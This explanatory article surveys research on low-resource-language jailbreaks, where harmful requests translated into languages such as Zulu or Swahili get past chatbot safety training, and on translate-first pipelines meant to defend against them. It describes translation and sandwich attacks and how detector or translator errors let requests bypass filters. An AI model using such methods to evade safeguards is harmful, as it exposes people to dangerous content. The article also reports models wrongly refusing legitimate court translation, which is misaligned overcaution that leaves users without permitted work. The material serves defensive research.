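# Translating non-English prompts into English as a defense against low-resource-language jailbreaks

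## Why might translating a request into English make a chatbot safer?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict how text continues. Because that text comes in many languages, the model can usually converse in many of them. The further training that teaches it to refuse dangerous requests covers far fewer languages and focuses mostly on English. Two groups of researchers measured the effect in 2023 and found that chatbots sometimes answered harmful requests in languages such as Zulu and Bengali that they refused in English.

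One proposed defense, called a translate-first pipeline, uses machine translation to turn each request into English before the safety check, before the chatbot writes its answer, or before both. Developers then don't have to repeat their safety training in hundreds of languages, but whether the defense works depends on why chatbots fail outside English.

### Safety training, jailbreaks and low-resource languages

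Developers usually teach refusal through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate sample answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the chatbot until its answers get high predicted ratings. If the raters rate a refusal higher than instructions for building a weapon, the chatbot becomes more likely to refuse. Before release, staff also try to provoke harmful answers, a practice called red-teaming, and the developer fixes the weaknesses they find.

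A safety filter, also called a guardrail or guard model, is a classifier or model separate from the chatbot. It labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe so that the service can block the unsafe ones.

A jailbreak is a request presented in a way that gets a model to give an answer its developers trained it not to give. Many jailbreaks rely on elaborate role-playing scripts, but a translation jailbreak changes only the language of the request. Researchers score jailbreaks by attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer, so a lower rate is safer.

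A low-resource language is one with little text available for training. Many studies count a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the training text for large models. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) gives Swahili's share as 0.0095% and Zulu's as 0.0011%. The label has little to do with how many people speak a language. Bengali has well over 200 million native speakers and still falls below the 0.1% threshold. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) points out that not everyone draws the line in the same place. The two 2023 studies, for example, draw it differently.

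### The two studies of 2023

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful English requests, into twelve languages, four at each of three resource levels. They sent the translated requests to the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, translated the answers back into English, and sorted them by hand into harmful answers, refusals and unclear cases.

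| Resource level | Attack success rate in each language | Success in at least one of the languages |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Zulu 53.08%, Scots Gaelic 43.08%, Hmong 28.85%, Guarani 15.96% | 79.04% |
| Medium | Bengali 13.27%, Thai 10.38%, Hebrew 7.12%, Ukrainian 2.31% | 21.92% |
| High | Hindi 6.54%, Arabic 3.65%, Mandarin 2.69%, Italian 0.58% | 10.96% |
| English, untranslated | 0.96% | not applicable |

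The right-hand column gives the success rate for an attacker who can try the same request in all four languages of a group and needs only one of them to work. The often-quoted 79% is this rate for the low-resource group, and no single language came near it. If success in each low-resource language had been independent of success in the others, the four rates would have combined to about 84%. The observed rate is close to that, so largely different requests got through in different languages, and a developer could not have fixed the problem by blocking one short list of requests.

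GPT-4 refused only 4.62% of the Hmong requests, a lower share than in any other language tested. Hmong's attack success rate was still lower than Zulu's because two thirds of the Hmong answers were unclear: GPT-4 produced nonsense, misread the request, or only named the language and translated the text. A translated request succeeds only if the model knows the language well enough to answer usefully and fails to refuse. A model could therefore become less safe in a language by getting better at it, if its safety training did not improve as well.

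*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) considers ordinary users as well as attackers. In an initial pilot, the researchers machine-translated 15 harmful requests from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 into 30 languages. ChatGPT's average rate of unsafe answers rose from about 11% in high-resource languages to 55% in low-resource ones. The rates were high partly because OpenAI's testers had crafted the requests to get past safeguards.

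For the main test, they added 300 requests, each the opening sentence of a conversation in Anthropic's red-teaming data. Native speakers translated all 315 requests into nine languages: Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese (high-resource); Arabic, Korean and Thai (medium-resource); and Bengali, Swahili and Javanese (low-resource). Other native speakers checked a random sample of the translations. The resulting collection, MultiJail, has 3,150 requests including the English originals and has since become a standard test set.

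Deng and colleagues tested the translated requests in two scenarios. In the unintentional scenario, the model receives only the translated request. This represents a user who asks a harmful question in their own language without trying to get around a safeguard. In the deliberate scenario, the same request comes with a popular English jailbreak script attached. Google Translate translated the answers into English, and GPT-4 then graded them. In the pilot, GPT-4's grades had agreed closely with those of human graders.

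| Model and scenario | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, accidental | 0.63% | 4.34% | 11.32% | 14.92% |
| GPT-4, accidental | 0.95% | 3.60% | 4.13% | 10.16% |
| ChatGPT, deliberate | 72.06% | 81.90% | 81.48% | 79.37% |
| GPT-4, deliberate | 28.25% | 40.21% | 37.14% | 44.76% |

In the accidental scenario, harmful answers tend to be more common in languages with less training text, but resource level is only a rough guide. ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 28.25% of requests in Bengali but only 7.94% in Swahili, and its rate in Thai, a medium-resource language, was 18.10%, higher than in Swahili. When an attacker could try all nine languages, the rate was 44.76% for ChatGPT and 27.30% for GPT-4.

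In the deliberate scenario, resource level hardly matters, and the unsafe rate is high even in English. A perfect translator would at best have given every request its English rate. That would have cut ChatGPT's average unsafe rate over the nine languages from 10.19% to 0.63% in the accidental scenario, but only from 80.92% to 72.06% in the deliberate one. Translation into English can address the gap between languages, but it doesn't stop an attacker whose jailbreak script already works in English.

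Marx and Dunaiski tested translation alone, so the figure comparable to their low rates is 7.94%. They instead compare their rates with ChatGPT's 83.49% in Swahili, which comes from the deliberate scenario, and take the difference as a sign of improved safeguards.

The two studies also report very different figures for the same version of GPT-4, with 53% for Zulu in one and an average of 10% for low-resource languages in the other. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of languages. Bengali is the only lower-resource language that both groups tested, and their results for it were close, at 13.27% on AdvBench and 12.7% on MultiJail. Yong's group classified Bengali as medium-resource, while Deng's group classified it as low-resource.

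These figures are old, and current rates are much lower for many models. Marx and Dunaiski tested single translated requests and found a rate above 10% only for a DeepSeek model. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports a 0.9% attack success rate in Amharic for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. But some models still have a gap between English and other languages. Ivanova found that Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller open model, complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Compliance includes any response other than a refusal, so the share of harmful answers will be somewhat smaller.

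### Two explanations of the gap

Yong and colleagues wrote that they had shown how translation gets past the safeguards but not why. They called the pattern mismatched generalisation, meaning that a model's abilities extend to a language that its safety training didn't reach. That could happen in two ways.

A model may answer a harmful request in a language such as Amharic because it understands the request well enough to answer but doesn't internally recognise it as harmful. Or it may recognise the harm but still not refuse, because its developers never trained it to refuse in that language. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) stress in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* that nobody can tell which failure occurred from the output alone, because both produce a harmful answer.

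If a chatbot answers harmful requests in low-resource languages because it fails to detect the harm, translating the request into English should provide most of the safety benefit. The model should then detect the harm and refuse, whatever language it replies in. Asking for an English answer without translating the request should help little, because the model would still fail to detect the harm.

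If missing refusal training is the problem, translating only the request should leave much of the safety gap in place. A model that reads a request in English but answers in Javanese is still writing in a language in which it wasn't trained to refuse. The model would have to answer in English too, and the pipeline would then translate the answer for the user. *English as Defense Proxy* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested the two hypotheses by varying the languages of the request and the answer separately, and concluded that missing refusal training was the main cause in the two open models it used.

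A safety filter that checks an English translation can block a harmful request even if the model would not have refused it. The filter only has to detect harm in English.

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared how models process harmful and harmless requests by examining their activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads. Outside English, the activations for the two kinds of request were often similar, which suggests that the models have trouble recognizing harmful requests in other languages. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English and 82.9% in Yoruba.

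Aziz and colleagues came to nearly the opposite view. Across 23 languages, the three open models they tested refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in low-resource ones. Yet a measure of harmfulness derived from the high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in the low-resource ones. The scores had only shifted downwards, so fewer harmful requests reached the level at which the models refuse. Artificially boosting the harmfulness signal restored many of the refusals.

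Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, object that this test was too easy. Its harmless requests were everyday instructions that look nothing like the harmful ones, so a measure could separate them by surface wording. Balani and Panda repeated the test with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They scored the measure by the probability that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing. In Qwen2.5-7B, the harder test lowered this score by an average of 0.017 in high-resource languages and 0.276 in low-resource ones. The score for Amharic was 0.561 on the harder test, barely better than guessing.

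Poor translation of the test requests does not seem to explain this. Telugu and Vietnamese had similar translation quality, but Telugu lost 0.208 and Vietnamese 0.019. However, with only nine languages, the effect of resource level was no longer statistically significant once Balani and Panda controlled for how many fragments the model splits each word into.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili and found that harmful requests kept less than 10% of the English refusal signal in most combinations of language and model. They suggest that the models encode the harmful concepts but don't pass them on to whatever triggers refusal. Their evidence that the models encode these concepts is thin. It rests on how similarly the models represent literal and locally adapted wordings of a request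 in the same language, and a model could represent two wordings similarly without recognizing either as harmful. The refusal signal could be weak either because the models don't recognize the harm or because they recognize it without triggering refusal.

Both failures probably occur, in proportions that vary with the model and the language. The results of Aziz and colleagues suggest this. After their repair, their classifier had wrongly labelled as harmless most of the harmful requests that Gemma-2-9B still answered. With Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier had correctly labelled about two thirds of the harmful requests that the model still answered. The faint signal also makes the predictions above less clear-cut. A request in English would presumably produce a full-strength signal, so translation alone might help even where the model had already recognised the harm. Studies of this sort need access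 to a model's internals, so they cover small open models and not the large commercial ones that most people use.

Whichever explanation is correct, and whether the English text goes to a filter or to the chatbot itself, a translate-first defense depends on the English version of a request being handled more safely than the original. This was easy to accept in 2023, since GPT-4 gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of plain English requests in both studies. But it has to be true of the particular model in use, and Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages.

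## How does a translate-first pipeline work, step by step?

A translate-first pipeline puts several programs between the user and the chatbot, and each works on the output of the one before it. In check-only translation, the safety filter reads an English version of the request, but the chatbot answers the original. In full English routing, the chatbot also reads and answers in English, and a translator puts its answer into the user's language. An English-thinking prompt instructs a multilingual model to think in English before replying, so it needs no translator.

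### From request to answer

Full English routing has the most stages, beginning with language detection. The detector labels the user's text with a language, such as "Swahili", and often a probability. A router then uses the label to send English requests straight to the safety check and everything else to the translator.

Language detectors score nearly perfectly on clean text but do worse on ordinary web text. NVIDIA's *Content Safety*, a documentation page for its NeMo Guardrails toolkit, reports that the toolkit's detector was 99.71% accurate on one dataset and 99.35% on another. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) collected lines of web text in 109 languages, labelled mostly by language researchers who speak them, and found no detector that did well on every kind of text. In *MixLID*, Hong, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested the GlotLID-v3 detector on both clean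 and web text. Its average F1 score, which penalizes both missed and wrongly assigned labels, was 99.6 on professionally translated sentences and 83.5 on the CommonLID web lines, though the web test covered fewer languages.

The worst detection error for safety is labeling a non-English request as English, because the request then skips translation. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues encountered this error when they used an automatic detector to remove stray English lines from their data. The detector mistook so many lines of Scottish Gaelic, Irish Gaelic, Nigerian Pidgin, Southern Sotho and Shona for English that they had to exempt those languages. A pipeline with the same detector would let many Gaelic requests through untranslated, and Scottish Gaelic had the second-highest attack success rate in the 2023 tests by Yong and colleagues.

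The translator receives the text, usually with its language label, and passes on an English version. Some translators, such as M2M-100, require users to specify both the source and the target language (Huang, Mo and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Large Language Models with Multilingualism*). With such a model, a wrong label could spoil the translation even if the router sent the text to the right place.

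The safety filter then classifies the English text as safe or unsafe, sometimes with the category of harm. If the text is classified as unsafe, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the chatbot writes its answer, and a filter can check that too, since an innocent-looking request sometimes leads to a harmful answer. NVIDIA lets developers switch on the request check and the answer check separately and choose a model for each.

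The last step, back-translation, translates the approved English answer into the user's language. Refusals don't need this step because a service can store translated ones in advance. NVIDIA's toolkit has stock refusals in nine languages and picks one based on the detected language. Swahili isn't one of the nine, so a Swahili speaker would get the refusal in English by default.

### Two Swahili requests in three designs

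| Design | What the request filter reads | What the chatbot reads | What the chatbot writes | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check-only translation | English translation | Original Swahili | Swahili | The chatbot's own Swahili |
| Full English routing | English translation | English translation | English | Swahili translation of the English answer |
| English-thinking prompt | Original Swahili, if there is a filter | Original Swahili plus an English instruction | Swahili | The chatbot's own Swahili |

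Suppose a farmer asks in Swahili which *dawa* to use against weevils in stored maize. The word can mean medicine, drug or pesticide, so the translator has to choose. Another user asks in Swahili for help with weapons.

With check-only translation, the chatbot reads the farmer's original question, so a poor word choice in the translation can't distort the answer. At worst, it causes a false alarm, if the English version seems to be about putting drugs in food. If the service also checks answers, it has to translate the chatbot's Swahili answer for the filter, but the farmer still receives the original. The English filter is the only new obstacle to the weapons request. If the filter misses it, the chatbot receives the original Swahili text and is just as likely to answer as it would be without the pipeline.

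Under full English routing, the chatbot never receives the word *dawa*. If the translation says "medicine", the farmer may get advice about medicine, and translating the answer back can introduce another error. Huang and colleagues call this approach pre-translation inference and warn that errors accumulate and that translation hides cultural and linguistic nuance. But the weapons request now has to get past both the filter and the chatbot's English safety training. Because the chatbot also writes in English, this design should help under either explanation of the safety gap.

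In *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) proposed the English-thinking prompt. After a standard opening line, it reads "Please think in English and then generate the response in the original language." The farmer's question reaches the chatbot unaltered because it doesn't pass through a detector or translator. For the weapons request, the developer relies on the chatbot's English safety training to take effect before it starts writing in Swahili.

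In a 2023 test on ChatGPT, the prompt lowered the average share of unsafe answers in Chinese, French, Japanese and Russian from 16.8% to 9.7%. The share fell from 13.0% to 2.7% in Russian but only from 23.7% to 20.3% in Japanese. None of the four is a low-resource language by the usual 0.1% threshold. Wang and colleagues noticed that answers written under the prompt resembled ChatGPT's English ones, for instance in opening with an apology, and took this as a sign that English safety training was carrying over. The resemblance is suggestive, but an instruction that only made ChatGPT more cautious could have had the same effect.

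Unless the model writes out its reasoning, the developer can't tell whether it reasoned in English, and the filter has no English text to check. Huang and colleagues describe a partial solution, a prompt that has the model translate the question into English and then work through it step by step. The translation then appears in the output, but it comes from the same model whose safety is in doubt.

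### X-Guard, a check-only system

X-Guard is an open system that does the checking in a check-only pipeline. It labels text as safe or unsafe and does not write answers, so developers can use it on requests, answers, or both. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) describe three parts in *X-Guard*: a language detector, a translator covering 132 languages, and a safety model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

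The translator is a version of mBART-50, a model that could already translate 49 languages into English. Upadhayay and Behzadan suspected that its training data contained little harmful text and that it might therefore translate such text badly. They took about 39,000 answers that an uncensored model had written to harmful prompts, translated them into 132 languages with Google Cloud Translation, and trained mBART-50 on a million of the resulting pairs to translate the text back into English.

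Upadhayay and Behzadan measured the improvement with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference translation. The average score rose from 22.56 to 39.72 for languages that mBART-50 already covered and from 3.62 to 19.07 for the new ones. The score for the new languages is still low, and the translator may handle real users' prompts poorly because it learned from Google's translations rather than from text written by speakers. Upadhayay and Behzadan acknowledge that it has trouble with slang and culture-specific harmful content.

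Upadhayay and Behzadan built the safety model by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on about 100,000 texts. Four language models and OpenAI's moderation service had judged each text, and it was labelled unsafe if at least two of the five judged it unsafe. The model learned to write a short assessment, then a label, then a code for the category of harm. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, adding one point for a correct label and subtracting a quarter of a point for a wrong one. The finished system labelled 97.2% of English test texts correctly but only 70.4% across the 132 languages, and they traced the low scores in several languages to specific translation failures.

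A bad translation doesn't always defeat the filter. In one example, a user writes in Maithili, a language of India and Nepal, about plans to burn down local government offices. The muddled translation mentioned the Gaza Strip and the relocation of a district office, but it also mentioned deliberate damage to a building's foundations. That was enough for the safety model to label the text unsafe. A check-only filter can succeed with a translation this poor because it only needs to detect harmful intent. A chatbot would struggle to answer a harmless question from a translation of the same quality.

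### Text in more than one language

A single language label can't describe a request that mixes languages. If most of the text is English, a detector may label the whole request English, and the non-English part won't be translated. Attackers can exploit this. Upadhayay and Behzadan's sandwich attack, for example, hides a harmful question among harmless ones in other languages.

X-Guard handles mixed text by splitting it before translation:

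1. It divides the text at the punctuation that ends sentences. Where that isn't enough, it cuts the text into groups of words, with the size of the groups depending on the length of the text.
2. A free software library called langdetect labels the language of each piece.
3. The system compares each label with the one before it. Neighbouring pieces in the same language become one block, and a change of label starts a new block.
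4. The translator turns the blocks into English one at a time, and the safety model reads the result.

The merging in step 3 matters because a translator handles a passage better than scattered fragments. In a test on 100 sandwich-style texts in five languages, half of them safe, X-Guard correctly classified 83 texts, while Llama Guard 3, Meta's 8-billion-parameter filter, correctly classified 62.

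The method is weakest on short text, which is what splitting produces. According to langdetect's page on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, results can change from one run to the next when a text is very short or ambiguous. In an example on the page, three words meaning "father mother son" are rated 57% likely to be Slovak, 29% Polish and 13% Czech. The library also recognizes only 55 languages, far fewer than X-Guard's translator covers. Swahili is among them but Maithili isn't, so Maithili text gets another language's label. That may do little harm as long as the label isn't English, since the text still reaches the translator.

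Many bilingual people switch languages mid-sentence, so splitting text at sentence boundaries can't fully separate the languages. A detector built by Hong and colleagues labels the language of each word or part of a word. On one collection of mixed text, it labelled 93.2% of these units correctly, compared with 33.6% to 71.6% for the three earlier tools they tested. Training on about 123 million single-language examples brought its accuracy to only 53.8%, and a further 634,000 mixed examples raised it to 93.2%. The tests paired European languages, Turkish, Indonesian and Chinese, mostly with English, so they don't show how well the detector would separate Swahili from English.

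Even if the pipeline labels each word by language, it still needs a translator that can handle a whole mixed-language sentence, because a translator given only the Swahili words would lack the context it needs from the English ones.

### A simple model of residual risk

A short formula shows how much harm gets past full English routing. Let t be the share of harmful requests that keep their harmful meaning in translation. Let E be the rate of harmful answers to those requests, which should match the model's ordinary English rate, and let D be the rate for requests that the translation distorts. With no filter, the overall rate R is:

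**R = t × E + (1 − t) × D**

If the translator is perfect, t is 1 and R equals E. Otherwise, the outcome depends on D, which could be lower or higher than E. A garbled request may lead to a useless, harmless answer. But a translation may lose the words that would have triggered a refusal and keep enough of the rest for the model to give real help.

Now add a filter that misses a share m of harmful requests. If its misses are independent of the model's failures, so that it is no more likely to miss a request the model would answer than one the model would refuse, the rate becomes:

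**R with filter = m × R**

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose 1,000 harmful requests arrive in Swahili, with t = 90%, E = 1% and D = 10%. The 900 well-translated requests produce 9 harmful answers and the 100 distorted ones produce 10, for a total of 19, or 1.9%. More than half of the harmful answers come from the tenth of requests that the translator distorted. A filter with m = 15% would cut the total to about 3.

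The assumption of independence is probably too optimistic, because a distorted translation can cause errors in both the filter and the model. If the filter misses 10% of the well-translated requests and 60% of the distorted ones, it still misses 150 of the 1,000, or 15%, but about 7 harmful answers get through, more than twice as many as before. In the worst case, the 150 would include all 19 requests that the model answers harmfully, and a filter that catches 85% of harmful requests would prevent no harmful answers. A developer therefore has to test the filter and the model together, since multiplying their separate scores can greatly underestimate the number of harmful answers that get through.

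Check-only translation needs a different formula, because the chatbot reads the original. Under the same assumption, its rate of harmful answers is m × S, where S is the model's rate of harmful answers in Swahili. If S is 10%, a filter with m = 15% results in 15 harmful answers per 1,000 requests, five times as many as full English routing with the same filter. Translation quality affects this rate only through m. The English-thinking prompt has no separate translation step to measure, so a developer can only test its final rate of harmful answers.

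To estimate t, a developer can borrow a quality check from *CultureGuard* (2025), which produced safety training data in several languages. *CultureGuard* translated English texts into each language and back, ran a safety filter on both English versions, and kept only the texts whose label stayed the same. The share of harmful texts that keep their label is a rough estimate of t. It could be too low because each text is translated twice, while a live request is translated only once. It could also be too high because machine-translated text tends to be tidier than what people type, and because a text can keep its label by chance, as in the Maithili example.

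### Choosing a translator

A developer can translate prompts with a dedicated translation model or a general language model. Dedicated models such as mBART-50 only translate, whereas a general model may refuse to translate harmful text or answer the request instead of translating it. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta, compared the dedicated model NLLB with three general models as the first step of a toxicity filter. With NLLB, the benefit of translating depended more on translation quality and on how well-resourced the language was than it did with the general models. This is a disadvantage of NLLB for low-resource languages, which most need the defense.

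General models may cope better with mixed sentences, but their performance varies widely. In tests reported by Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 27.64 BLEU when it translated mixed Hindi and English without worked examples, while the small open model LLaMA-7B scored 1.44. Both models are now old, so the only lesson is that developers should test mixed text separately.

Upadhayay and Behzadan think their translator lost quality because a single model had to cover 132 languages. They suggest using separate models for high-resource and low-resource languages, or for different language families or scripts, and choosing between them based on the detector's label. A wrong label would then send the text to the wrong translator.

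### Keeping the original text

After translating a prompt into English, a pipeline can discard the original or keep it alongside the translation. Keeping it preserves slang, names or local references that the translation may have lost. A second filter that works in the user's language could check the original, and the service could block the request if either filter flags it. *PolyGuard*, for example, checks requests and answers directly in 17 languages, though X-Guard covers 132.

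Under this rule, the filters miss fewer harmful requests but block more harmless ones. Suppose the English filter misses 15% of harmful requests, the second filter misses 40%, and their errors are independent. Then only 6% of harmful requests get past both. But if each filter wrongly blocks 5% of harmless requests, together they block almost 10%, so the farmer asking about weevils is nearly twice as likely to be refused as with one filter.

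The chatbot could also receive both versions. The original would let it work out which meaning of *dawa* the farmer intended, but because the model's refusals are weaker in Swahili, including that text could undo some of the protection. A cautious developer might send both versions to the filter and only the English one to the chatbot.

### When detection or translation fails

Sometimes the detector can't identify the language, or the translator returns nothing, repeats itself, or leaves half of the text untranslated. If the pipeline fails open, it passes the original request to the chatbot, which gives attackers a reason to write text that breaks the translator. Failing closed means refusing the request, which is safer but shuts out people whose languages the tools handle worst, most of whom have asked for nothing harmful.

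Gentler options include asking the user which language they are writing in, trying a second translator, or letting the chatbot answer the original prompt and holding the answer back until a filter has checked it. Mistaking Swahili for English is a worse detection error than the reverse, because the prompt then skips the defense instead of just being translated unnecessarily. It therefore makes sense to skip translation only when the detector is very confident that the whole text is English.

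Defaults need the same care. NVIDIA's toolkit defaults to English for any language outside its list of nine, which is harmless because the label only affects the wording of a refusal. In a router, the same default would let every request in an unrecognized language skip translation.

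## How much does routing requests and answers through English reduce harmful answers?

Full English routing changes the language of both the request and the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested these changes separately in *English as Defense Proxy*. When they switched only the answer to English, attack success in low-resource languages fell by about 85%. Switching only the request reduced it by 31% in one model and 3% in the other. Both models were small, though, and a 2026 study of larger ones found nearly the reverse in two African languages. No published study appears to have measured attack success for the whole pipeline with a separate machine translator, so estimates of its benefit have to come from experiments on parts of it.

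### Changing the language of the request or the answer

Zhang's team sent the MultiJail requests to two open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, in three forms. For Javanese, the model received the Javanese request on its own, the English request after the words "Please answer in Javanese", or the Javanese request after "Please answer in English". Models sometimes ignore such instructions, so the comparison covers only requests that a model answered in the intended language all three times.

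| Model | Request | Answer | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | User's language | User's language | 2.08% | 5.17% | 18.79% |
| Llama-3-8B | English | User's language | 1.93% | 2.59% | 13.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | User's language | English | 1.19% | 0.86% | 2.89% |
| DeepSeek-7B | User's language | User's language | 10.62% | 31.99% | 28.04% |
| DeepSeek-7B | English | User's language | 5.97% | 22.79% | 27.10% |
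| DeepSeek-7B | User's language | English | 5.31% | 6.80% | 4.05% |

The English requests are MultiJail's originals, so they serve as a flawless translation. Using them barely changed DeepSeek's rate of harmful answers in low-resource languages, though it should have removed most of the gap if the main problem were a failure to recognize harm. When DeepSeek instead read the request in the low-resource language and answered in English, the rate fell to 4.05%, which is hard to explain unless it could already recognize much of the harm. This is consistent with refusal training having had no effect on these models' output in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili. The pattern is much weaker in high-resource languages, where English requests and English answers helped about equally on DeepSeek.

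English requests did have some effect inside the model. The researchers checked for English refusal words such as "sorry" and "cannot" among the 40 words or word fragments that Llama rated most likely to come next. For languages such as Swahili and Javanese, these refusal words appeared about four times as often when the request was in English, with an instruction to answer in the other language, as when the request was translated into that language. This often wasn't enough to make Llama refuse in that language.

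The experiment's instruction, "Please answer in English", is itself an English sentence, and it may have made the models more cautious regardless of what followed. The language check also changed the sample by discarding some requests. Llama's low-resource rate was 25.1% over all the MultiJail requests, well above the 18.79% in the table, so the discarded requests probably included a disproportionate share of successful attacks. No condition had both the request and the answer in English, as full English routing would. Full routing would presumably do at least as well as an English answer alone, but the experiment can't confirm that.

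### A different result in larger models

In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) varied the languages separately for ten models that can fetch web pages. Four of the models were commercial: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1. Each of the 296 harmful requests included a link to a page offering direct help with it. The model decided whether to fetch the page and then wrote its answer.

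To test the effect of the answer's language, the researchers kept the request in English, translated the page, and required an answer either in English or in the page's language. The commercial models gave harmful answers 50.3% of the time in English and 57.4% of the time in the other languages. Just over half of the answers that became harmful had been refusals in English. The increase came almost entirely from Chinese and Hindi, where the rate rose by 12.3 percentage points. In Igbo and Swahili it rose by 1.4 points, too little to distinguish from no change.

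Translating the request had a much larger effect in those two languages. With the page left in English, the average share of harmful answers after a fetch rose from 46.5% for English requests to about 76% for Igbo and 67% for Swahili. The models also fetched pages for more of the harmful requests, so these averages don't cover identical requests. But among requests for which a model had also fetched a page when asked in English, the share of harmful answers still rose from 45.2% to at least 66% in every other language.

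For Igbo and Swahili, putting the request into English seems to have mattered far more than putting the answer into English, the opposite of the result for Llama and DeepSeek. The larger models may carry their refusals over into Swahili once they have read the request in English. The page may also matter, since it supplies harmful material that the small models had to produce themselves. Nawal and colleagues never required a model to answer a Swahili request in English, so their results don't show how much harm an English answer alone would have prevented.

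Some of the protection came at the fetching step, before the model wrote anything. The commercial models fetched the page for 39.1% of harmful requests in English and 73.3% in Igbo, but for about 95% of harmless requests in both languages. After both fetching and answering, 17.7% of harmful English requests ended in a harmful answer, compared with 28.2% to 55.3% in the six other languages. Perfect translation into English could at best have lowered those rates to 17.7%.

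Writing in English doesn't make every model more likely to refuse. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) examined refusals when models handled sensitive legal texts. When translating these texts, OpenAI's GPT-OSS refused least often when writing in English and most often when writing in Italian. These refusals were mistakes, since court translation is legitimate work, but they suggest that the language in which a model refuses most often depends on how its developer trained it.

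### Telling the model to think in English

The English-thinking prompt is the simplest way to bring English into the process. In a 2023 test by Wang and colleagues, it cut unsafe answers from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) by 42% on average, ranging from 14% in Japanese to 78% in Russian. The share of unsafe answers fell from 15.2% to 7.7% in Chinese and from 15.4% to 8.1% in French. The test covered only insults, crime and ethics, and it left out Bengali, the language in which ChatGPT had done worst on the researchers' wider test, with 37.4% of its answers unsafe.

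Those results are now mainly of historical interest, because many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, often in English without being told to. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports that when tool-using models received prompts in Indian scripts, about 99% of the characters in their reasoning were plain Latin letters and symbols. Models instructed to reason in the language of the task did so less than 1% of the time. An instruction to think in English would change little for such models.

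English reasoning also doesn't guarantee a safe answer in another language. *ACTR* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaced a model's reasoning about each translated MultiJail request with the reasoning it had written for the English version. The model then answered in the user's language. Across six languages, the average attack success rate fell only from 16.09% to 16.03% for Qwen3-8B and from 8.41% to 7.99% for Gemma4-12B. In Bengali, Qwen's rate rose slightly.

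Much of the original reasoning was probably in English already, so the swap may not have changed much text. Still, the models sometimes reasoned safely and then answered harmfully. On a multilingual version of AdvBench, Qwen did this for 13.97% of requests in Nepali, 8.89% in Bengali and none in English. This fits the earlier finding that small models have trouble refusing in languages their safety training didn't cover.

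Zhang's 2025 study also tested a stronger instruction to think and answer in English. In low-resource languages, it cut attack success from 25.1% to 5.40% on Llama and from 29.7% to 12.38% on DeepSeek, reductions of 78% and 58%. This is the closest published approximation of full English routing, though it didn't use a translator for prompts or answers. DeepSeek's 12.38% is about three times its rate with English answers in the earlier comparison, which excluded cases where the model used the wrong language. Part of the difference may come from cases where DeepSeek didn't follow the instruction to use English. A pipeline that gives the chatbot only English text would depend much less on the chatbot following an instruction to switch languages.

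### How safety training compares

The same study compared the instruction with four methods that train the model further:

- Two earlier methods translate English safety examples into each language. One trains on those examples alone, and the other mixes in general conversation data.
- Self-Defense, from Deng and colleagues, has the model write safe answers in English and translate them into other languages to make its own training data.
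- E-Proxy, the study's new method, trains on English harmful requests that begin with an instruction such as "Please answer in Javanese". The correct answer is always the same refusal sentence in the requested language.

E-Proxy needs only one translated sentence per language. The researchers used 50 AdvBench requests in each of ten languages, then tested the models on MultiJail requests in the users' own languages.

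The table below shows attack success in low-resource languages and scores on a multilingual four-choice exam, where guessing would score 25.

| Defense | Llama-3-8B: attack success | Llama-3-8B: exam score | DeepSeek-7B: attack success | DeepSeek-7B: exam score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 47.0 | 29.7% | 31.6 |
| Instruction to think and answer in English | 5.40% | not measured | 12.38% | not measured |
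| Translated safety examples | 2.01% | 25.2 | 4.02% | 30.0 |
| Translated safety examples and general data | 6.88% | 10.1 | 4.34% | 29.5 |
| Self-Defense | 16.4% | 32.5 | 17.0% | 31.6 |
| E-Proxy | 0.11% | 44.2 | 0.95% | 30.6 |

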